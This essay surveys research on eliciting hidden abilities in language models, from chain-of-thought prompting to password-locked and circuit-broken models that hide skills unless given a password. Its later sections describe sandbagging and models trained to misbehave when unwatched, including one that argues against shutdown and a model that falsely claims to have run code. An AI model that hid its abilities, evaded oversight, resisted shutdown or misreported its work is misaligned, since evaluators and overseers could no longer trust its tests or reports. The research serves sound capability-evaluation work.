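Kojima, Gu and colleagues removed the examples in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022). They added "Let's think step by step" after each question, let the model write, and then sent its text back with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to get a final answer. They mostly used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. On MultiArith, another set of word problems, adding the sentence raised the model's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7%. Giving it eight examples with answers but no working raised accuracy only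 to 33.8%.

| Model | Benchmark | Change to the prompt | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B | GSM8K | working added to the examples | 17.9% | 56.9% | Wei and colleagues |
| Codex (trained on code) | GSM8K | working added to the examples | 19.7% | 63.1% | Wei and colleagues |
| text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | working added to the examples | 15.6% | 46.9% | Wei and colleagues |
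| PaLM 8B | GSM8K | working added to the examples | 4.9% | 4.1% | Wei and colleagues |
| PaLM 540B | GSM8K | one sentence, no examples | 12.5% | 43.0% | Kojima and colleagues |
| text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | one sentence, no examples | 10.4% | 40.7% | Kojima and colleagues |
| text-davinci-002 | Tracking three shuffled objects | one sentence, no examples | 31.3% | 52.4% | Kojima and colleagues |
| text-davinci-002 | CommonsenseQA | one sentence, no examples | 68.8% | 64.6% | Kojima and colleagues |

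Some of the gains come partly from how the answers are formatted. On a task about whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, adding "Let's think step by step" raised the score from 12.8% to 91.4%. But when Kojima and colleagues worded the request for the final answer differently, the score without that prompt was already 53.8%, so much of the original gap came from answers in the wrong form. The wording hardly affected the arithmetic results. On MultiArith, it raised the score without the prompt from 17.7% to 22.7%.

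People cite these results as proof of a latent capability because the weights were the same before and after. Wei and colleagues concluded that standard prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. For instance, two of them tried and failed to write worked examples that would get a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third then wrote some that got the model to do it perfectly.

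### Finding the steps without asking for them

Kojima and colleagues added the same sentence to the prompt for every task, so it is unlikely to have taught the model anything about apples or shuffled objects. The worked examples contain more information, but their content seems to matter less than one would expect. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that such examples help even when their reasoning steps are incorrect.

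Small models also did not benefit from the examples. PaLM with 8 billion weights did slightly worse with them, and Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent but illogical steps. We would expect this if the prompt worked as a reminder, like the friend's remark that helped Maisy remember her combination.

Because any prompt might contribute something to the answer, Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, left out the instruction to reason step by step. They gave models a question in a bare question-and-answer format and changed only how the program picked the next token, the small piece of text that a model produces at each step. Such tests usually use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Wang and Zhou instead started one answer from each of the ten most probable first tokens and continued every answer greedily.

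In one test question, a glass costs $5, every second glass costs 60% of that, and the task is to find the price of 16 glasses. Greedy decoding gave $60, as did most of the answers that started with other tokens. The answer that started with the tenth most probable token began "We can calculate the price of 16 glasses", worked through the discount, and reached the correct total of $64.

Wang and Zhou also needed a way to choose one of the ten answers without knowing which was right. A majority vote would have picked $60. They instead measured the model's confidence, defined as the gap in probability between the two most probable tokens, averaged over the tokens of the final answer. The gap was 0.029 for the greedy answer, $60, and 0.994 for $64. They checked the first 100 GSM8K questions by hand and found that 88% of the most confident answers contained written steps.

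Choosing by confidence raised the GSM8K score of PaLM-2 Large from 34.8% to 63.2%, and that of Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, from 9.9% to 25.1%. These were base models, whereas text-davinci-002 had already been post-trained, so the result is direct evidence of what they learned in pretraining. PaLM-2 Large also came close to the 67.8% scored by a version that Google had tuned on instructions, including many worked solutions. Its score on whether a celebrity was born in an even or odd year rose from 57% to 95%, because the better answers stated the year first.

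With ordinary random sampling, Mistral-7B scored 7.5%, lower than with greedy decoding, because it nearly always began with a direct answer. So the model assigned some probability to reasoning step by step, but a user would rarely have seen it do so.

Wang and Zhou acknowledge a limit to this finding. They could find correct steps when a problem took one or two, but rarely when it took three or more. With two possible coin flips, their method raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy from 70% to 94%. With four, accuracy went from 48% to 55%, and guessing would get about 50%. For artificial tasks like these, they think the worked examples in standard prompts do teach the model, because the examples show it how to record the state after each step and it mostly copies the pattern.

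### What writing the steps adds

These results show that the models could already produce the steps, but not that they could already produce the answers without them. The correct answers that Wang and Zhou found mostly included steps, and there is good theoretical reason to think that writing the steps is part of the calculation.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a fixed number of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token from what the layer below computed for that token and the ones before it, so a result can feed only into the layers above. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps of a calculation fit into one pass when each step needs the result of the previous one. A longer prompt gives each layer more tokens to process in parallel, but it doesn't add layers.

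A model can get around the limit by writing, because the network starts again from the bottom layer after each new token. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model that writes a thousand tokens passes information through the network a thousand times in sequence, with the tokens carrying it from one pass to the next.

Take five cups holding balls A, B, C, D and E, in that order. Someone swaps the contents of cups 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 5. A person or a model can follow this by writing the arrangement after each swap:

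- start: A B C D E
- after the first swap: B A C D E
- after the second: B C A D E
- after the third: B C E D A

When a model writes out the order after each swap, each line depends only on the previous line and one swap. A list of a thousand swaps therefore takes more steps than a list of three, but the steps are no harder. Without the written steps, the model has to get from the list of swaps to the final order in a single pass. It can combine the swaps in pairs, then the pairs in pairs, and so on, which takes about ten rounds for a thousand swaps. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, while the number of layers is fixed.

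Li and colleagues prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, which rounds its numbers to a fixed number of digits, cannot combine arbitrarily long lists of rearrangements of five objects in one pass. It can if it first writes a number of tokens proportional to the list's length. If the network may use more digits for longer inputs, as many other proofs allow, the impossibility depends on an unproved conjecture that most complexity theorists believe. For four objects or fewer, circuits of fixed depth are known to suffice. When Li and colleagues trained transformers on such tasks, those that wrote out steps needed only a few layers, while those that did not needed many layers or failed.

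Other results are more general. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proved that constant-size transformers can solve two basic kinds of mathematical problem by writing out derivations in ordinary notation. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that what a transformer can compute depends on how many steps it may write. According to the summary in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), if the number of steps may grow polynomially with the length of the input, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that with no limit on the steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, and so can carry out any computation.

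Two of Wei and colleagues' controls fit this account. In one, the model was prompted to write a row of dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation it needed. LaMDA, another Google model, scored 6.4% on GSM8K with the dots, against 6.5% with ordinary examples and 14.3% with worked ones. The dots gave it more passes but no record of intermediate results. In the other control, the model wrote its reasoning after the answer and scored 6.1%. If the worked examples had helped only by making the model draw on relevant knowledge, the order should have mattered little. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) reviewed over 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. They found that step-by-step prompting had strong benefits mainly on tasks involving maths or logic, which also fits this account.

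The theorems concern inputs that can grow without limit, whereas a GSM8K problem takes only a handful of steps, so they do not show that one pass *could not* have solved the problems of 2022. Depth also helps a great deal. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) describes a reasoning task that a transformer can do without written steps if its number of layers grows only as the logarithm of the problem's size. In He and colleagues' experiments, small transformers without written steps did well on short inputs and failed as the inputs got longer, but those with more layers could handle longer inputs before failing. A large model with dozens of layers may have ample depth for the cafeteria problem and still never have learnt to use it that way. The theory therefore explains how written steps can add something that no single pass could supply, but it leaves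 open whether models lacked depth or training for school arithmetic.

### Multiplying with pencil and paper

Anyone who counts a model's written steps as outside help has to explain why we don't count a person's written steps the same way. Few adults can multiply 4,738 by 2,956 in their heads, but someone who gets it right on paper can still multiply, since the paper only holds her partial results. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers similarly compares a chain of thought to thinking out loud, where the steps a person speaks feed back into her reasoning.

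The reply seems right about the scratchpad. Everything on it came from the model's own weights, and the model would need the same loop of writing and rereading to produce any sentence longer than one token. A calculator is different, and Wei and colleagues measured its effect by passing the equations in the written steps to a separate program that did the sums. On MAWPS, a set of simpler word problems, this raised the accuracy of UL2, a model with 20 billion weights, from 19.1% to 42.7%, so the extra correct answers came partly from arithmetic that UL2 did not do. PaLM 540B rose only from 56.9% to 58.6% on GSM8K, which means that it had been doing nearly all of its own sums.

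A person may be able to multiply on paper but not in her head, since the two abilities depend on different conditions. Similarly, PaLM could solve over half of the GSM8K problems by writing out the steps before anyone showed it a worked example. It could not reliably solve them by answering immediately, and prompting it with worked examples did not change that.

The comparison also assumes that the person knows how to multiply. Paper doesn't help someone who has never learnt a method unless the method is written on it, as it was in the prompt that explained how to carry the ten. It therefore matters whether the method came from the model or the prompt. "Let's think step by step" contains no method, but some of Wei and colleagues' prompts do, such as those for joining the last letters of several words. The examples raised PaLM 540B from 7.6% to almost 100% on two-word names, but Wei and colleagues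 acknowledge that the model only had to repeat the same steps with new letters.

The two 2022 papers together give a rough check on whether a model needs examples to work out how to join the last letters of the words in a name. Kojima and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 four-word names and no examples, and adding "Let's think step by step" raised its score from 0.2% to 57.6%. The model evidently already had a workable method. PaLM's near-perfect score alone is weaker evidence that PaLM had one, because its prompt included worked examples.

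### When the steps became the default

Developers now train models to write out steps before they answer, so prompting a model to do so makes less difference than it used to. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that this training has also made step-by-step reasoning work in smaller models than before. Models built to reason at length this way are called reasoning models.

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) compared the prompt "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer directly. They tested eight models on 198 PhD-level science questions, asking each question 25 times under each prompt. Among the three reasoning models, "Think step by step" raised average accuracy by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini but lowered it by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and replies took 20% to 80% longer. Average accuracy rose by 4.4% to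 13.5% for models without built-in reasoning, but some of them became less consistent. For example, the share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly all 25 times fell by 17.2%.

Reasoning steps can still matter even when prompting for them brings only small gains. He et al. had open reasoning models of up to 32 billion weights write out their steps on two sets of competition mathematics problems, then deleted the steps before the models answered. Accuracy fell by between 52 and 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling the tokens reduced it as much as deleting all the steps. Part of the fall may come from putting the models in a situation their training didn't prepare them for, so it is not a clean measure of what they could do in one pass. Still, the fall is much larger than any gain "Think step by step" now brings.

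Models' default behavior has also changed since 2022. Meincke and colleagues found that many models without built-in reasoning also wrote out some steps without being told how to answer, and that telling them to answer directly could make them perform worse. To see what a model can do, a tester may now have to avoid asking for a direct answer, whereas in 2022 she had to add a sentence asking for steps.

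Prompts can still affect how long a model works on a problem. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, describes asking ChatGPT-5 to count the references in a document. It reasoned for under five seconds in one conversation and wrongly answered 77, but got the count right in a new conversation after reasoning for about 400 seconds. The guide recommends telling models to "think hard" instead of leaving the amount of reasoning to them, but also cites results in which step-by-step prompts lowered reasoning models' scores on a range of tasks from cognitive psychology.

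## Models trained to hide an ability

Nobody could independently check whether the models of 2022 already had the ability that step-by-step prompts seemed to bring out. A failure to elicit an ability is just as hard to interpret, because the tester's methods may be poor. Testing those methods requires models known to have a hidden ability, and the surest way to get one is to train a model to hide an ability it has.

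In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied models trained to perform a task well only when the prompt contains a certain phrase. They built these artificial cases because researchers knew of only a few natural ones. They informally define a model as having a capability if it does the task well under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability. For translating French words, telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. This definition excludes prompts that contain the solution, which were a problem for Harding and Sharadin's definition, but people still have to judge what is reasonable. A password is easy to judge because it doesn't help with the task. The usual one in these experiments, "This problem is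 quite special, read it carefully!", contains nothing about programming or algebra.

### Locking and unlocking

Greenblatt and colleagues locked the programming ability of Deepseek-Coder, a model with 7 billion weights, behind a password. They collected strong answers from a version of Deepseek-Coder that they had tuned on GPT-4's solutions, and poor answers from Pythia-1B, a much weaker model. Then they fine-tuned Deepseek-Coder to give the strong answers when the prompt contained the password and the poor ones when it didn't. Most of the prompts paired with poor answers contained a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so that the model would respond only to the correct password and not to any odd opening.

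The resulting model writes code like Pythia-1B unless it is given the password. The experimenters know the password, so they can measure how well the model does with and without it. They then try to close the gap without using the password.

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on four main tasks: solving programming problems, solving mathematics problems, explaining the mistake in a faulty program, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest this is because a whole program gives the model more to learn from than a single-letter answer and is harder to memorise.

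One program can't teach a model to program, so its effect must come mostly from what the model had already learnt. The effect also spread to other kinds of problem, which supports this explanation. Fine-tuning on one area of mathematics unlocked the others, and fine-tuning on easy problems unlocked hard ones. When a single model was locked on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations of one also raised its score on the other. This happened even when each subject had its own password, although those locks were less effective to begin with. On MMLU, how far the effect spread depended on the subject of the demonstrations.

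The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used demonstrations from Llama-7B, which often gets problems wrong, the locked model outperformed Llama-7B but often did much worse than it could with the password. They point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model, and that their result makes such a test less conclusive.

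On two of the four tasks, fine-tuning on a few of the weak model's poor answers also raised the locked model's score slightly, though much less than good demonstrations did. The poor answers can hardly have taught it anything, so almost any further training seems to have weakened the lock a little.

### When there is nothing to reward

Sometimes testers have no good answers to show the model but can recognise one when they see it. Greenblatt and colleagues tried several forms of reinforcement learning for this case. In one, called expert iteration, the locked model attempted 640 problems without the password, and the experimenters fine-tuned it on the 64 best answers. They repeated this 50 times.

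Suppose the locked model gets one attempt in a hundred right. A round then yields about six correct answers, which all go into the training set of 64, so about a tenth of the training set is correct, compared with a hundredth of the model's attempts. After a few rounds, the model may get most problems right. But if it gets only one attempt in 100,000 right, it will probably not produce any correct answers in the 32,000 attempts it makes over all 50 rounds.

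Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is very bad at mathematics, and it failed when the locked model imitated random text. Reinforcement learning often needed fewer steps if the experimenters first fine-tuned the model on a few mediocre answers, presumably because this made the model more likely to succeed by chance.

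This failure matters because testers may lack good demonstrations where they most need them. If a model can do something that no human expert can, nobody can write the demonstration. Testers would then depend on reinforcement learning, which works only if the model shows a trace of the ability before training starts.

### Harder locks

*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that recovering a hidden ability is weak evidence for an elicitation method if the ability was easy to recover. It adds that a model with a low score may have lost the ability rather than hidden it. An experimenter therefore needs a model whose ability stays hidden under ordinary elicitation attempts, and a way to show that the model still has it.

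In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) used circuit-breaking to make password-locked models harder to unlock. This training diverts a model's internal activity when the password is absent. They compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering (altering the model's internal activity). On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the abilities of both the ordinary locked models and the circuit-broken ones, but steering didn't. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's ability. They concluded that testers should fine-tune whenever they can, and that combining methods seems to help.

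Later work complicates this advice. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on both kinds of locked model, using versions of Mistral. It reports the following accuracies (in per cent) on multiple-choice questions. "Instruct" means the model had been post-trained to follow instructions before the locking.

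| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's reply | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
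| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |

On the ordinary locks, five examples in the prompt did much better than fine-tuning, whose results varied widely from run to run. Fine-tuning may have done worse because Niyigaba and colleagues used only a small number of demonstrations, and multiple-choice questions are the one task for which Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds. These locks may also not resist prompts well. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that they made no special effort to protect theirs against clever prompts, so success with a prompt is weak evidence that prompting is a good method in general. On the circuit-broken base model, writing the start of the reply worked well and the five examples hardly helped, so a tester who had tried only the examples would have concluded that the model knew very little.

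Steering also now looks more effective than earlier studies suggested. The list of numbers that a layer computes for a token can be pictured as a point in space. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, found the direction in which this point moves when the password is present, and measured how far along it the point lies in the locked and unlocked states. In one small model, it lay at −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. As they moved it between the two, accuracy stayed low for over half the distance and then rose sharply. A push that stops short of this threshold has almost no effect, which would explain why earlier steering failed. Le and colleagues instead moved the point directly to its unlocked position at a few layers. On eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between scores with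 and without the password, about as much as fine-tuning did.

To know the unlocked value, one must already have seen the model unlocked. Two to five examples are enough, and they can come from another subject. Examples from school science recovered about 90% of a hidden ability to answer questions about hazardous topics. Without access to the password, a variant of the method recovered only about 28%. *Activation Flow* (2026) describes a method that instead needs only the correct answers to some questions. With 40 of these answers, it raised the average accuracy of six locked models from 5% to 85%, compared with 88% for fine-tuning and 92% for models not trained to hide an ability.

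The starting accuracy of 5% is well below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among the four options. A model that gives valid answers but is right this rarely must be able to identify many of the right answers in order to avoid them. When a model is instead locked to imitate a weaker one, as in the work of Greenblatt and colleagues, its score does not reveal the hidden ability in this way.

The new kind of steering still failed against circuit-breaking. Le and colleagues built their own circuit-broken model, and neither steering nor fine-tuning recovered more than a fifth of its hidden performance. The model certainly still had the ability, because it did nearly as well as before when given the password, and removing the weights added by circuit-breaking restored the ordinary password lock. On the circuit-broken model released by Hofstätter and colleagues, steering seemed to recover 89%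 of the hidden performance when the model only had to choose a letter, but the text it wrote was mostly incoherent, and the figure fell to 35% when only coherent answers were counted. Testers using the same methods without the password could easily have concluded that these models lacked the ability.

### Training only part of the model

Fine-tuning has the opposite weakness, because with enough of it almost any model will learn the behaviour in the examples. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by updating only a small, randomly chosen share of the weights that fine-tuning would normally adjust. They expect a model that already has the hidden behaviour to pick it up despite this restriction, and a model that doesn't have it to struggle.

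Kane and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when told that nobody would review their replies. One ignored obvious dangers in the user's plans, and another argued against being shut down. Ten kinds of prompt failed to distinguish these models from controls without the hidden behaviour. The researchers then fine-tuned both groups on 450 examples of the behaviour, updating 5% of the weights, and the models that already had the behaviour learnt it faster than the controls. This difference disappeared when they updated all the weights, and neither group learnt anything when they updated too few.

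This study also covers behaviours that nobody planted, unlike most of the work on locks. An earlier search over a very large number of prompts had found that Qwen3.6-35B, an openly available model, sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. It found no prompt that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues updated 5% of the trainable weights, the model's score for falsely claiming to have run code was 64% of its score under full fine-tuning. For each of the other two behaviours, the figure was 0%.

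These are tendencies rather than abilities, though, because the model could already write the words involved in all three behaviours. Kane and colleagues also compared two behaviours in Gemma 3, a Google model. Gemma sometimes expresses distress in long conversations, and updating 5% of its weights was enough to bring this out. To get it to answer English questions in Greek, they had to update at least 25%. Gemma can presumably write Greek already, so needing more training doesn't show that a model lacks an ability. It may only show that the model isn't inclined to use the ability in that situation. Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often their method misses a hidden behaviour or reports one that isn't there, and an auditor who uses it has to guess the behaviour beforehand to write the examples.

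### An ability that nobody hid

An ability can also be hidden because a model has learnt it before it has learnt to respond to requests for it. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, observed this in small models that generate images. They trained a model on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, each with numbers describing its colour and size. They never showed it a small blue circle. To draw one on request, the model has to treat colour and size as separate features that it can combine in a new way. Park and colleagues saved copies of the model throughout training and tested each copy in three ways:

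- They gave it the ordinary description of a small blue circle.
- They exaggerated the colour in the description, asking for a stronger blue than any in the training pictures.
- They gave it the ordinary description but strengthened the part of its internal activity that corresponded to blue.

Some of the five training runs succeeded with the ordinary description after about 8,000 training steps, and others never did. The exaggerated description and the internal change both worked in every run from about 6,000 steps. So for at least 2,000 steps, the model could draw small blue circles but didn't when given the ordinary description.

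Pushing the model towards blue failed before 6,000 steps, so the push can't supply the ability without something the model learns around that time. Park and colleagues also took the component that processes the description from a fully trained model and put it into earlier copies. Copies from about 6,000 steps onwards could then draw small blue circles on request. After that point, therefore, the model was mostly learning to connect the description to an ability it already had.

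The same paper reports a more extreme case with photographs of celebrities. A model trained on men with and without hats, but only on bareheaded women, still could not produce a woman in a hat on request after 2 million training steps. Changing the model's internal activity made it produce one from about 500,000 steps onward.

For the circles, the models seem to have acquired the ability at about 6,000 steps. Harding and Sharadin should agree, because the exaggerated colour is just an unusual prompt, and the model reliably succeeds when given it. The hats are harder for them because, if no prompt ever works, the model has the ability on their definition only if a change to its internal activity counts as a background condition. It could count, since the weights stay the same, but a person who can only type prompts will never get the model to produce the picture. Millière and Rathkopf look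 for competence in the computation itself, so on their view the model had the ability from about 500,000 steps, whether or not any prompt could elicit it.

Language models may not go through the same stages. Park and colleagues mostly used tiny pictures with two or three features, and they knew which features to look for because they had chosen them, whereas someone looking for an unknown ability in a language model has no list to work from.

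### From planted abilities to natural ones

A locked model practised its ability during training with the password, and its experimenters separately trained it to do badly without it. An ability that nobody has discovered may never have worked. The model might know every fact a task needs and be able to do every step, but never have combined them. In that case, there is no lock to remove, and the complete ability may not exist.

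Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge several differences of this kind. They trained the strong answers into their models, so those answers may be easier to elicit than an ability the model picked up by chance. The weak model also learnt by imitating the strong one, so even its poor answers were attempts at the right task, which reinforcement learning could build on. A real model might never attempt the task. For these reasons, they think their results apply less to accidental failures of elicitation than to deliberate ones. Niyigaba and colleagues note that models have deliberately underperformed in controlled tests without anyone instructing them to.

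In an experiment that tests part of the difference, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models to apply simple functions to short lists of numbers. Some learnt the whole task first and had the password lock added later, while others learnt the task and the lock together from the start. The second group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, though still only a small number. So it matters whether a model used its ability freely before the ability was suppressed. But even the models locked from the start had practised the full task with the password. A model whose ability was never organised for use would have had no such practice. It might need far more demonstrations, and at some point it would be learning the task from them.

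The inference from planted to natural cases is therefore strongest for abilities that post-training has suppressed, such as those behind a refusal. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), fine-tuning can mask a base model's capabilities in a way that simple changes to the model easily reverse, much like an ordinary password lock. The inference is weakest for abilities that no training has required the model to use. Park and colleagues' image models fall somewhere in between, since they had never drawn the picture on request but had everything needed to draw it.

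Testers can still learn something about the harder cases from the easy ones. If a method can't unlock an ordinary password-locked model, there is little reason to trust it to find an ability that was never in working order. Success on a password-locked model isn't enough reason to trust it either. Failure on a circuit-broken model is weaker evidence against a method, because the model's makers built it to resist elicitation and a natural ability may have no such defence. If a handful of demonstrations in one subject improves a model across many others, the model probably had the ability already, even if nobody hid it. If the model needs thousands of demonstrations and improves only on similar problems, these experiments can't tell us whether training slowly brought out an existing ability or taught a new one.

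## How much information fine-tuning adds

An experimenter who locks a model knows beforehand that it has the ability. Nobody knows this about an ordinary model, so researchers have looked at how much information training must supply before the model succeeds. Training should need to supply only a little if the weights already contain the ability, and usually much more if they don't.

The best-known version of this idea is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment (here, the post-training that turns a base model into an assistant) mainly teaches it which formats to use with people. As evidence, they showed that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples could make a base model good at following instructions.

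Raghavendra and colleagues objected in 2024 that performance on many tasks keeps rising long after the first few fine-tuning examples. They reasoned that if pretraining had already supplied the capability, a little fine-tuning should bring out all of it.

Both findings can be true of the same model. Suppose 1,000 examples take a model from 10% to 70% on some test, and another 100,000 take it to 80%. A defender of the hypothesis will cite the first gain of 60 points, and a critic will cite the last ten. The hypothesis doesn't specify how well the model has to do, or how to measure what training adds. The number of examples is a crude measure, since an example can be anything from a single letter to a page of working.

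### The shortest program that would do

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the complexity of a task in bits. They define a task as a set of possible inputs, a probability for each, and a rule for scoring the outputs. Its complexity at a given score is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score. A program that solves 90% of school word problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it would have to handle ordinary English as well as arithmetic.

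They then let the program use a model's weights without counting them towards its length. The shortest such program gives the task's complexity conditional on the model. Subtracting this from the original complexity gives the information that the model contains about the task:

information in the model = complexity without the model − complexity with the model

If the shortest program for a task were a billion bits long without the model and 5,000 bits long with it, the model would contain nearly a billion bits of information about the task. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that many tasks need a long program on their own but only a short one when a pretrained model is available.

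The subtraction shows that Maisy contains no information about the combination of her safe. She needs 33 bits to open it, and a machine that dials the number without her needs the same 33 bits, so the difference is zero. Needing only 33 bits doesn't mean that she nearly had the ability. The task isn't complex, so the hypothesis doesn't apply to it.

No general method can compute the length of the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs that work and measured those. Each one gives an upper bound, because a shorter program may exist that nobody has found. They used three main strategies:

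- The program contains a prompt with some solved examples and puts it before each question.
- The program contains training examples, fine-tunes the model on them, and then answers the questions.
- The program contains a small set of trained weights and adds them to the model.

They compressed the prompts and training examples with the model itself, so text that the model already predicted well took up few bits. They did not count the bits in standard software libraries.

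They tested three open models, SmolLM3 with 3 billion weights and Olmo3 with 7 billion and 32 billion, on GSM8K, English-to-French translation, and IFEval, an instruction-following test. With an empty prompt, the base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the larger Olmo3's score to 72.2%. In translation, 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference version.

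Prompts scored best among the shortest programs, training examples among those of medium length, and added weights among the longest. A single curve of score against program length therefore fits all three kinds of evidence for the hypothesis, which had seemed unrelated.

The curve also explains the disagreement with Raghavendra and colleagues, since the early gain fits the hypothesis and the slow later gain fits their objection. The first 4,358 bits raised the larger Olmo3's score to 72.2%. A program of 151 kilobytes, nearly 300 times as long, raised it only to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't draw a line between superficial and substantial training because they see no principled place for one.

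### Before and after post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared the same models at different stages of training. With randomly initialised weights, the smaller Olmo3 scored at most 1.1% on GSM8K with any program. With pretrained weights, its best score was 67.6%, which took a program of about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes). SmolLM3's score on the same test levelled off only with a program of 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) made little difference for either model.

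Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance accessible and that post-training makes it reachable with a much shorter program. The drop from megabytes or gigabytes to about a kilobyte doesn't show that post-training only elicited existing abilities, because any training that leaves an ability in the weights will shorten the program needed afterwards. Once Maisy has memorised the combination, she needs no more bits to open the safe, even though she had to be taught it. Both models' post-training also included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, and the researchers acknowledge that this may explain part of the drop. SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K also rose from 58.4% to 82.8% after post-training, and none of their programs reached that higher score with the pretrained weights.

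The 6.2-gigabyte bound is particularly loose. SmolLM3's roughly 3 billion weights take up about 6 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so a program of 6.2 gigabytes could contain a complete replacement model and run it without using the original. The GSM8K training data take up only about 30 million bits, or under 4 megabytes. A program that contained the data and repeated the fine-tuning should reach the same score at less than a thousandth of the length.

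The subtraction that shows how much a model contains about school mathematics also requires the length of the shortest program that solves the problems without any pretrained model. This length is even harder to estimate, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues say they have no good way to do so. They therefore report only the complexity that remains with the model's help.

### Counting what training absorbs

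One can also measure how much a model learns from an ordinary fine-tuning run, instead of looking for the shortest program. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) does this with the model's loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. If that probability is p, the loss is −ln p nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

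They explain the measure with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model. Both have the training questions, but only Alice has the answers. Alice sends Bob the answers one at a time, in a code based on the model's current predictions, so answers to which the model gives a higher probability take less space. After each answer, both train their copies on it in the same way. By the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, and the total length of her messages is the sum of the model's losses on each example, measured just before training on it.

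Some of that total is surprise that training never removes. To leave it out, Donoway and colleagues subtract the loss that the final model would have on the same number of new examples:

excess description length = sum of first-sight losses − number of examples × final test loss

Here is an invented run with four examples and a final test loss of 0.5 nats.

| Example | Probability given to the correct answer | Loss at first sight | Loss above 0.5 |
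|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 14% | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 37% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 61% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | | 6.5 | 4.5 |

The excess description length is 6.5 − 4 × 0.5 = 4.5 nats, or about 6.5 bits. If another model also starts at a loss of 3 but falls to 0.5 after a single example, its losses add up to 4.5 nats, and subtracting 2 leaves 2.5 nats, or about 3.6 bits. Both models start and finish at the same loss, but the second gained less information from fine-tuning, as we would expect if it already had more of the ability.

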